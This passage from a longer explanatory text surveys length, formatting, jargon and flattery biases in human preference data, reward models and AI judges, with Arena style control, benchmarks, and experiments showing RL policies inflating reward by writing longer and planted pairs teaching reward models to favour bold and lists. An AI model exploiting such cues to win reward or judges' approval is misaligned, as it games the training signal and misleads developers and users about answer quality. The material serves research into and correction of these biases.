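Not every preference dataset clearly favors longer replies. In the pairs that *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) examines, choosing the longer reply is barely more accurate than a coin toss, and no simple rule based on length gets above 53%. An earlier version of the paper examined only 500 pairs and found that the rejected replies were longer on average. With 500 pairs, chance alone can move such a percentage by four points either way, so small samples are a poor basis for judging whether a dataset favors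 length.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to choose between answers on behalf of simulated students. AI judges have a reputation for favoring long answers, but this one chose the longer answer in 44% to 52% of comparisons. An answer one standard deviation longer than usual had a 46–48% chance of beating an otherwise equal one when the student and the two writing styles were held fixed. The judge had a description of each student, which may have been a better basis for choosing than length, so the result may not hold for a judge without such instructions.

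Formatting has received less attention than length. Andy Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 Arena battles from eleven features, including word count, headings, bold text, bullet points and a score for flattery, without using the meaning of the answers. His predictions had an AUC of 0.656, meaning they ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count contributed most by far, followed by bold text and paragraph structure. Bullet points slightly lowered the chance of winning after accounting for the other features, and flattery made no detectable difference.

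### Pairs made by a strong and a weak model

Some developers produce preference data without a judge. They have two models from the same family answer each prompt, and record the larger model's answer as the preferred one. This is cheap, and the larger model usually does write the better answer. But any habit in which the two models differ then predicts the label, whether or not it has anything to do with quality. Curci and colleagues measured how often the larger model's answer was also longer:

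| Larger model | Smaller model | Larger model's answer longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 723 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 1B | 44% | −8 |

A reward model trained on the Qwen pairs could get four labels in five right by choosing the longer answer. That shortcut would fail on the OLMo pairs, where the larger model's answers were, if anything, slightly shorter. Qwen3 32B has eight times as many parameters as Qwen3 4B, but it wrote longer answers than the small model no more often than Qwen3 4B did. Length in these pairs seems to depend more on the particular model than on how good it is.

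The same problem affects any feature that an answer either has or lacks. Suppose the larger model uses it in a share p of its answers and the smaller model in a share q. Curci and colleagues show that the feature alone then predicts the label with accuracy

½ + ½ × |p − q|

If the larger model puts headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a rule based only on headings predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't lower that accuracy, because the gap between the two rates stays the same. Headings can also predict the label within each subject when the overall gap is near zero. For example, the larger model may use more headings in mathematics and fewer in programming, so that the differences cancel in the total.

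The OLMo pairs show that preferred and rejected answers of equal length can still be told apart by their formatting. For answers to school mathematics problems, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on formatting marks such as bold text and hash signs, leaving length out. Its AUC was 0.83 for one of the OLMo pairs and 1.00 for another pair of models, which means formatting marks alone perfectly separated the preferred and rejected answers in the latter pair.

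Drawing the answers from many models weakens such signals, because a model that uses many headings will be the stronger one in some pairs and the weaker one in others. This probably helps explain why the longer answer won only 55% of the time in the judge-ranked dataset. But mixing models can't remove a signal that comes from a trait stronger models share. If better models tend to write longer answers, length will still predict the label, however many models contribute.

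### Style control on Arena

Arena publicly ranks models by users' votes, so a model might rise in the ranking by writing longer answers. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction called style control, which it described in *Does style matter?* (2024).

The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with one strength r for each model instead of one reward for each answer. Style control starts by counting four things in every answer: its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each battle it then computes the relative difference between the two answers on each count:

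(count for A − count for B) ÷ (count for A + count for B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 on this measure and answers of 500 and 520 tokens by only 0.02, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. After rescaling these differences so that their effects are comparable, LMSYS adds them to the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

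The z's are the four rescaled differences, and the γ's measure how much each one affects the vote. A single regression estimates the γ's and all the strengths together. The style-controlled ranking then sorts the models by r alone, in effect predicting which would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

An invented example that considers only length shows how two models can swap places in a ranking. The models, Wordy and Terse, are compared in 1,000 battles. Wordy's answer is one unit longer than Terse's in 700 of them, the same length in 200 and one unit shorter in 100.

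| Wordy's answer | Battles | Wordy wins | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 700 | 455 | 65% |
| Same length | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Shorter | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **555** | **55.5%** |

The ordinary formula uses only the bottom row and puts Wordy's strength 0.22 above Terse's, because σ(0.22) is 0.555. With length included, the best fit has a γ of about 1 and puts Wordy's strength 0.4 below Terse's, so Terse ranks first. These values match the other rows, since σ(−0.4 + 1) is 65%, σ(−0.4) is 40% and σ(−0.4 − 1) is 20%. On the display scale Arena has described, which multiplies strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, Wordy's lead of 88 points would become a deficit of 160.

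The real effect of length is about a quarter of the invented one. These are the estimates from August 2024 and from LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), which also took emoji and tone into account:

| Feature | 2024, formatting only | 2024, length and formatting | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
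| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

If one unit is a standard deviation, an answer one unit longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time when the models are equally strong and the formatting is the same. An answer with one unit more of lists wins less than 51% of the time. The estimated effect of lists was more than three times as large when the formula left out length, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

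Small effects can still move a model a long way when many models have nearly equal scores. These are some of the overall ranks from August 2024, on a leaderboard where models can share a rank:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
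| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Two small, cheap models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the ordinary ranking. Many users found that hard to believe, and style control removed the tie.

Tone also seems to matter. In the 2025 data, answers that an AI classifier labeled very positive beat neutral ones 64% of the time, while the number of emoji made almost no difference. When tone and emoji were also held fixed, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked lower. The 64% is a raw win rate, which doesn't account for other ways the very positive answers may have differed from neutral ones.

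LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time, in votes through July 2025. Style control is now the default view of the text leaderboard, according to *Chatbot Arena* by LLM Reference, an independent tracker. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site stopped using style control by default for AI search, after noticing that style had different effects there. In May 2026 Arena added two similar corrections for battles that begin in the middle of a chat, one for the advantage of the answer shown on the left and one for the advantage of models from the company that wrote the earlier replies. Scale AI, which runs a rival public ranking, controls for loading time as well as length and formatting, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

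Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Yann Dubois and colleagues published earlier in 2024, was a predecessor of style control. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The length-controlled version uses a regression that includes the difference in length to estimate the win rate the model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and applies the function tanh, which flattens out for large values, so one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as 0.995. A model that already writes far longer answers than the baseline therefore gets almost no further correction for writing even more. Arena extended the method from one cue to four and from an AI judge to human voters.

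### When better answers are also longer

LMSYS acknowledges that style control could remove real differences in quality. Its example is a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it better.

Because the formula includes each model's strength, it doesn't attribute every win by a good, long-winded model to length. The length coefficient comes largely from battles between the same models, such as those in which Wordy won 65% of the time with longer answers and 20% with shorter ones. If Wordy's short answers did badly only because voters like long answers, the correction is right. But the short answers may also have been worse, for example because they left out the steps of a solution. In that case the coefficient partly reflects quality, and style control removes credit for that quality from every model that tends to write at length.

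In the invented example, Wordy's correct rank depends on how much of the effect of length came from better content. Wordy's answers were 0.6 units longer on average, so the correction lowered its strength by about 0.6. If a third of the effect came from better content, Wordy should get 0.2 back and would still be behind Terse. If more than two thirds did, Wordy should have kept first place. We cannot work out that share from the votes. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that cues such as length are partly informative about quality, and that preference data alone cannot fully separate what causes a better answer from what merely accompanies it.

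Andy Liu tried to avoid the problem by analyzing only battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points. The coefficient for word count was 76% lower than in his main analysis, which suggests that much of the raw link between length and winning came from stronger models writing more. The AUC for all style features fell to 0.585, which leaves most of the outcome unexplained, although Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models. Models with the same overall win rate can also give answers of very different quality to a particular request. The control for English proficiency in Fleckenstein and colleagues' first study was incomplete in the same way.

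Changing which answer is longer is more informative. *JudgmentBench* (2026) started with pairs of AI-written texts in which one was better by design. The better text was longer in 99.3% of pairs, and people chose it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then generated new versions of weaker texts that were longer than the excellent ones, and had some of the same people judge again. By their calculation, about two thirds of the original preference for the better text was associated with length. They note that this still doesn't measure bias, because the extra length may have added useful analysis and rewriting may have changed the quality in other ways.

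*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality of an answer into two parts. The first, desirability, covers matters such as trustworthiness and does not depend on length. The second is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. On this definition, a correction that removes every effect of length also removes credit for information.

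One argument from the dispute over SAT essays, that development takes words, still applies to AI answers. The defense of length as a sign of fluency does not, because a language model can write 2,000 words as readily as 200. Counting length is also easier to justify for Arena's voters than for examiners, because the voters wrote the requests themselves, and if they want more detail, providing it is part of being helpful. But a visitor who votes right after skimming two answers may be rewarding the appearance of thoroughness. A model gets full credit for the effect of length in Arena's ordinary ranking and almost none in the controlled one, so the rank it deserves probably lies somewhere between the two.

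Style control adjusts a leaderboard but leaves the votes unchanged, so a reward model trained on them can still learn the cues. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used 140,000 Arena votes to build Arena-StyleConflict, a test of reward models on pairs where style conflicts with the voter's choice. The five models they tested agreed with the voters in 20.3%, 22.9%, 34.1%, 36.2% and 50.7% of pairs, so four did much worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The test somewhat exaggerates the problem, because exceptions to a pattern include a disproportionate share of careless votes, and a reward model that disagrees with a careless vote may be right. But careless votes alone would pull agreement toward 50%, so they cannot easily explain a rate as low as 20.3%.

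## Experiments on people and AI systems that compare answers

Arena's votes do not show how much of a long answer's advantage comes from its content. Counterfactual pairs, which researchers used to study spelling and vocabulary in essays, avoid this problem. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs from AI answers and gave them to people, reward models and AI judges.

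### Answers rewritten twice

The study used 100 questions to test each of five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). The questions for length, structure and jargon were real ones from Chatbot Arena. The flattery questions were generated to express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were research questions about language technology, which call for specific answers.

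GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered each question and then rewrote its answer to strengthen one feature, for example to make it longer without changing anything else. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature, and the experiment compared the two rewrites. Comparing the first rewrite with the original answer would also have measured the unrequested changes a model makes when it rewrites a text, such as smoothing a clumsy phrase or dropping a caveat. Changes that occur in every rewrite are present in both versions and largely cancel out.

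Some of the paper's paired answers still differ in more than the feature being tested. In one example, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, while the long one also mentions jogging, cycling and 30 minutes a day, so it adds information as well as length. In another, the vague answer is a labeled list and the specific one is prose, so a reward model biased toward lists might score the vague answer higher because of its layout.

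Two measures summarize the choices:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's

Ideally, a model's skew would match the human one rather than be 50%, since people may have good reasons to want a list. But a model with the same skew as people can still disagree with them on individual pairs. If people and a model each chose the longer answer in 40 of 100 pairs, but never in the same pair, their skews would be equal and they would disagree on 80 pairs.

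Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. For four features, the judges were crowdworkers in the United States and Britain, who had to justify each choice in writing. Judging vagueness required specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's authors did it, and they knew what the experiment was testing.

### Where models and people disagreed

The four reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority chose it in 33.7%. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for the human majority. The reward models also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, more often than the researchers did. They chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about the same rate as people. Averaged over the five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The rate was lowest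 for structure, at around 13%, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. If the reward models' choices on jargon had been unrelated to people's, the two would have disagreed in about 49% of pairs, so the models agreed with people no more often than unrelated choices would have.

The three AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) differed most from people in how they judged length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

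The human samples are small. The 33.7% for length is 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 44%. The top of that range is still well below the reward models' 60%, so the difference in skew is probably real.

The miscalibration result is less secure because it depends on the majority being right about each pair. Based on the agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report, all three labelers chose the same answer in about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the flattery pairs. Three people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time, or slightly less if they sometimes called a tie. The labelers leaned towards shorter answers overall, but their majority on any particular pair was close to arbitrary, and no model could predict it well. Agreement was higher for jargon (32%), lists (42%) and vagueness (57%).

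### The training data and a repair

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these pairs. When only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the labels human, although Skywork also includes pairs that other researchers made with AI.

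Jargon slightly helped an answer in the training data but hurt it badly in the experiment. This is probably because technical words in ordinary answers often accompany real expertise, whereas in the experiment they replaced plain words that meant the same thing. The reward models learned the association and applied it where the expertise was missing, much as e-rater rewarded BABEL's rare words.

On the rewritten pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that the models' preferences exaggerate mild patterns in the data. Part of this exaggeration comes from how skew works. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 54.4% win rate for jargon corresponds to an added reward of only 0.18. But if two answers are otherwise equal, even 0.18 makes the one with jargon win every time. A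 model that had learned the 54.4% rate exactly could therefore have a skew of 100%.

The proposed fix adds counterfactual pairs to the training data. The researchers took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, with the original winner still marked as better. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

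The average hides large differences between features. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Feature | Skew | Miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

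Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain, and the vagueness result was measured against the authors' own opinion. The length result is weak partly because the labelers agreed little with one another. The repair may have done harm on lists and flattery. In every new pair, the losing answer has the feature, so the model learns to penalize the feature instead of ignoring it. That works for jargon, which people also disliked, but not for lists, which people wanted.

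Training on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 new pairs for each, worked about as well as training on each one separately. The combined training reduced the skew for jargon to about 23%, close to the 20.9% found in people. It reduced the skew for length only to 45.2%, well above the 33.7% found in people.

### Assertive wording and factual errors

In these experiments, padding and jargon swayed people less than they swayed reward models. People did less well at noticing false statements than at resisting padding and jargon. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions asked for a cautious, uncertain style, an authoritative, persuasive style, simple language or complex language. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each text,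 a second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

Crowdworkers missed many factual errors and places where an answer misrepresented the material in the request. They missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They judged the cautious answers to contain more factual errors than answers written without any instruction about tone, but the researchers found that the cautious answers contained fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

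The instructions changed the content of these texts as well as their tone, so the texts are not counterfactual pairs. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison. But crowdworkers and researchers judged the same texts, so a difference in content cannot by itself explain why they disagreed more about the assertive ones. The researchers' own labels are a greater weakness, because the researchers knew the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

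Complex language did not have this effect. The crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors hardly varied with complexity, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complex texts.

Overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. These figures don't establish a bias, because better answers may also sound more confident. Confident wording would deserve some credit if models used it only when they had reason to be sure, but *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the assertiveness of a model's wording correlated at just 0.064 with its internal certainty.

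An earlier part of Hosking and colleagues' study suggests why the missed errors matter for training. The researchers used the errors marked by one group of crowdworkers to predict another group's quality ratings. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Checking a fact takes more effort than spotting a refusal. Neither this study nor the one by Bharadwaj and colleagues varied how long people had to read, so we don't know whether more time would help them catch errors.

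### RM-Bench

Experiments that use human opinion as the standard are subject to its faults. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) avoided much of this problem in *RM-Bench* by testing reward models on pairs in which one answer is wrong. The prompts cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. For mathematics and programming, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and used automatic checks to find one correct and one incorrect answer to each prompt. For general knowledge, they got GPT-4o to insert factual errors, and people verified the results. The safety pairs test whether a reward model prefers a refusal when a request is harmful and a proper answer when it is harmless but sounds alarming.

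GPT-4o also wrote each answer in three styles: a concise summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with formatting such as headings and bold. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine pairings. In the three "easy" pairings, the right answer is more detailed or more formatted. In the three "normal" ones, the styles match, and in the three "hard" ones, the wrong answer is more detailed or more formatted. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three levels.

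In one example, a reward model scored answers about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The correct one-sentence answer received 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its reward only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong answer's reward to 4.66, enough to beat the correct answer.

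The best reward model overall in 2024 scored 46.6% on hard pairs, slightly worse than guessing. These are its results and some later ones, in percent:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
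| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, with more training data | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The later figures come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models trained on 26 million carefully selected preference pairs. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), the Llama 8B version led the public ranking on RewardBench 2, a newer general test.

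A rough calculation suggests that most of the improvement on hard pairs came from recognizing errors better, and only a little from giving less weight to style. It assumes that the reward gap between right and wrong answers follows a normal distribution and that a richer style adds a fixed bonus. To reproduce the 2024 model's scores, the right answer needs an average lead of about 0.67 standard deviations and the style bonus has to be about as large, so the two cancel on hard pairs. For the newer Llama 8B model, the lead is about 1.64 and the bonus about 0.39. If the bonus had stayed at its old size, the hard score would still have risen to about 84%.

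Strong results are not yet typical. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on the older Skywork data. Before any correction, it scored 42.4% on hard pairs. Five openly available reward models that Liu and colleagues tested for *BIASREDUCER* scored between 44.6% and 60.0%. Not every model favors rich styles. One chat model used as a scorer in RM-Bench got 57.5% on easy pairs and 69.4% on hard ones, so it seems to have favored the plainer answer.

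### JudgeBiasBench

RM-Bench covers only length and formatting. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench to test twelve influences, including confident tone, flattery, citations and the order of the answers. They started with answer pairs that had human preference labels. For stylistic cues, a Google model rewrote both answers, weakening the cue in the better one and adding it to the worse one. For example, it might add a reference to an invented handbook to a false claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9.

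Their main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

correct judgments that became wrong after the change ÷ all judgments that were correct before it

These are the rates for some of the 18 judges, in percent:

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Flattery | All influences tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 10.2 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
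| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 39.7 | 35.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B (v0.2) | 22.2 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 13.6 | 20.6 |

The first three are AI judges. The others are reward models, which were tested on only nine of the twelve influences because they score one answer at a time. Accuracy on the unaltered pairs predicted these rates poorly. Another reward model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, was about as accurate as Skywork-Reward-V2 (83.1% and 83.0%) but lost 23.3% of its correct judgments, about twice Skywork-Reward-V2's 11.4%.

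The rate counts only judgments that changed from correct to wrong, but any rewriting can tip a close decision either way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 judgments from correct to wrong and 291 from wrong to correct, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118. Measured by net change, the strongest judges look much more robust than a rate of 10% suggests.

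The way Zhou and colleagues chose their pairs may overstate how well strong judges resist superficial cues. They kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the answer that people had preferred, which left 291 of the 500 length pairs. This filter removes pairs in which rewriting reversed the real order of quality, but it also removes pairs in which the cue led Gemini to choose the worse answer. Judges that resemble Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore faced an easier test than the researchers designed.

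The AI judges in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and susceptibility to length has varied widely between models for years. In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that GPT-4 was much less likely than other judges to prefer answers padded with repeated lists. GPT-6 Luna showed no preference for longer answers when it chose on behalf of simulated students. It is therefore unclear whether the newest judges share GPT-3.5's weakness.

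Both benchmarks treat style as irrelevant to quality. This is safe when the better-looking answer is wrong, but in ordinary use people sometimes ask for a particular style. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on sets of four answers in different styles, where the best answer depends on the prompt. The best of 24 models picked the right answer from a pair 70% of the time and from the full set 49% of the time. A judge that ignored style completely would presumably also do badly on this test.

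### Agreement and conflict with the essay experiments

Findings on elaborate vocabulary are mostly similar in essay scoring and preference judgments. Essays with rare words tend to get high scores, but the words raised scores little or not at all when researchers isolated their effect. Similarly, answers with jargon were slightly favored in preference data, but when Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the effect of jargon, answers with jargon lost four times out of five. In both cases, software trained on the scores or labels learns the association. The same explanation fits vagueness, though the human evidence on vagueness comes from only three people.

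The results on length conflict. In the human preference datasets, the longer answer usually won, but when one answer was a lengthened version of the other, people chose the longer version only a third of the time. People probably mostly reward what long answers usually contain, as they would in giving Ben a higher mark than Ana. But the experiment may also have made the labelers unusually alert to padding, because they saw the padded answer next to its shorter version and had to justify their choices in writing. A visitor to Arena sees two unrelated answers, and an essay rater sees Chloe's padded essay without a concise version beside it. The experiment therefore shows that people can recognize padding under good conditions, but not that they usually do.

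The results for structure conflict in the opposite direction. In Arena's estimates, lists have almost no influence once length is held constant, but in the experiment the more structured answer was preferred in nearly nine in ten pairs. GPT-4o was instructed to make the answer "more structured", so it may have improved the order and paragraphs as well as adding bullets. These changes could have made the text easier to follow, as with the well-organized essays that trainee teachers preferred, so the preference is not clearly a bias.

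The halo effect also appears in both essay scoring and judgments of AI answers. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request, the crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it. Those errors and contradictions do not depend on the request, just as an essay's arguments do not depend on its spelling.

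AI judges may have a stronger version of this problem. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four AI judges to rate answers separately for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For most pairs of criteria, the rankings correlated above 0.93. Some of this correlation could be justified, since a better model may be better at several things at once. But the separate scores left 26% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o mini, and up to 90% for a version of DeepSeek-R1, so a detailed rubric does not guarantee that an AI judge's verdict follows from it.

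## What models learn when training rewards superficial cues

A biased reward model does limited harm while it only ranks finished answers. The harm grows when developers train a policy on its rewards, because training can turn a slight preference in the labels into a pattern that appears in most answers.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose a reward model gives answers with a bulleted list a bonus of 0.4, which matches a 60% preference among labelers. The simplest way to use this model is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the developers keep the one with the highest reward.

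Suppose the policy puts a list in 30% of its answers. If the N answers are otherwise equally good, the winner has a list whenever at least one of them does, so the share of winners with a list is 1 − 0.7ᴺ. Real answers also differ in quality, so the last column below assumes the rest of the reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Answers per prompt (N) | Winners with a list, equal quality | Winners with a list, varying quality |
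|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 35% |
| 4 | 76% | 39% |
| 8 | 94% | 43% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 46% |

When the answers are equally good, the size of the bonus makes no difference, so 0.01 would have the same effect as 0.4. Lists spread more slowly when quality varies, because a good answer without one can still win.

Training repeats this selection. If the policy learns to write like the winning answer in each group of four, the share of its answers that use lists rises from 30% to 39% in the first round, and the second round starts from 39%. After five rounds the share is about 78%, provided the answers still vary in quality as much as they did at the start.

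Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model has a known end point, which Lamparth and colleagues use in their analysis:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(reward / β)

If lists are unrelated to anything else the reward model rewards, a bonus of 0.4 multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.4/β). With β at 1, the share of lists rises from 30% to 39%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 96%. Training usually stops before it reaches this point, but the formula shows that the policy can exaggerate the labelers' preference even if the reward model does not.

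### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of a model's gain in reward came from writing longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on three preference datasets: WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. Stack's labels come from votes on technical questions at Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers in each pair under different instructions, such as to be unhelpful in the losing one.

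| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To get the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token length ranges and averaged the gain in reward within the ranges. The rest of the total gain came from the shift to longer answers. On Stack, the answers were already near the length limit before training, so the policy had less room to increase its reward by writing more.

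The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because the trained policy's answers were so much longer than the original policy's that few groups contained answers from both. When the researchers repeated the training with a stronger penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%, so most of the gain was still attributed to length. The method also counts any gain from useful content in longer answers as a gain from length, so it measures how the policy raised its reward, not how much of the reward was undeserved.

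The reward models followed length more closely than the labels did. If reward and length are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.72 means that the longer of two WebGPT answers gets the higher reward about 76% of the time, compared with 55.7% in the labels. Some increase is expected because labels contain random error and a reward model's scores do not. But Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward models' predictions during training and found that they were close to even on most pairs. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. Length was apparently one of the few patterns the models could learn easily from these labels.

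A second experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. In an AI-based evaluation, the resulting answers beat the untrained model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63% of the time.

A preference for long answers in the evaluation does not by itself explain the WebGPT result. The policy trained on length alone averaged only 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for straying from that model ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to gain length. If so, it may have learned to write a little more like Ben than like Chloe.

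### Bold text and lists from a few hundred pairs

Singhal and colleagues worked with cues already present in the data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, planted the cues themselves, which allowed them to follow a cue from the labels to the policy. They started with 71,600 preference pairs, deleted every pair containing the format in question, and added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the other lacked it. Then they tested the reward model on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in the format:

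| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Version with bold preferred | Version with a list preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.70% is about 500 pairs. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because those pairs were the reward model's only evidence about the format, and none contradicted the others. In ordinary data, thousands of other pairs would include lists in both winning and losing answers.

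Best-of-N selection with a reward model trained on both kinds of planted pairs raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. For the training experiments, Zhang and colleagues switched to a starting model that rarely used bold. They compared three methods: direct preference optimization (DPO) on answers from the starting model, three rounds of DPO, each on new answers from the updated model, and PPO, which also scores new answers throughout training.

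| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
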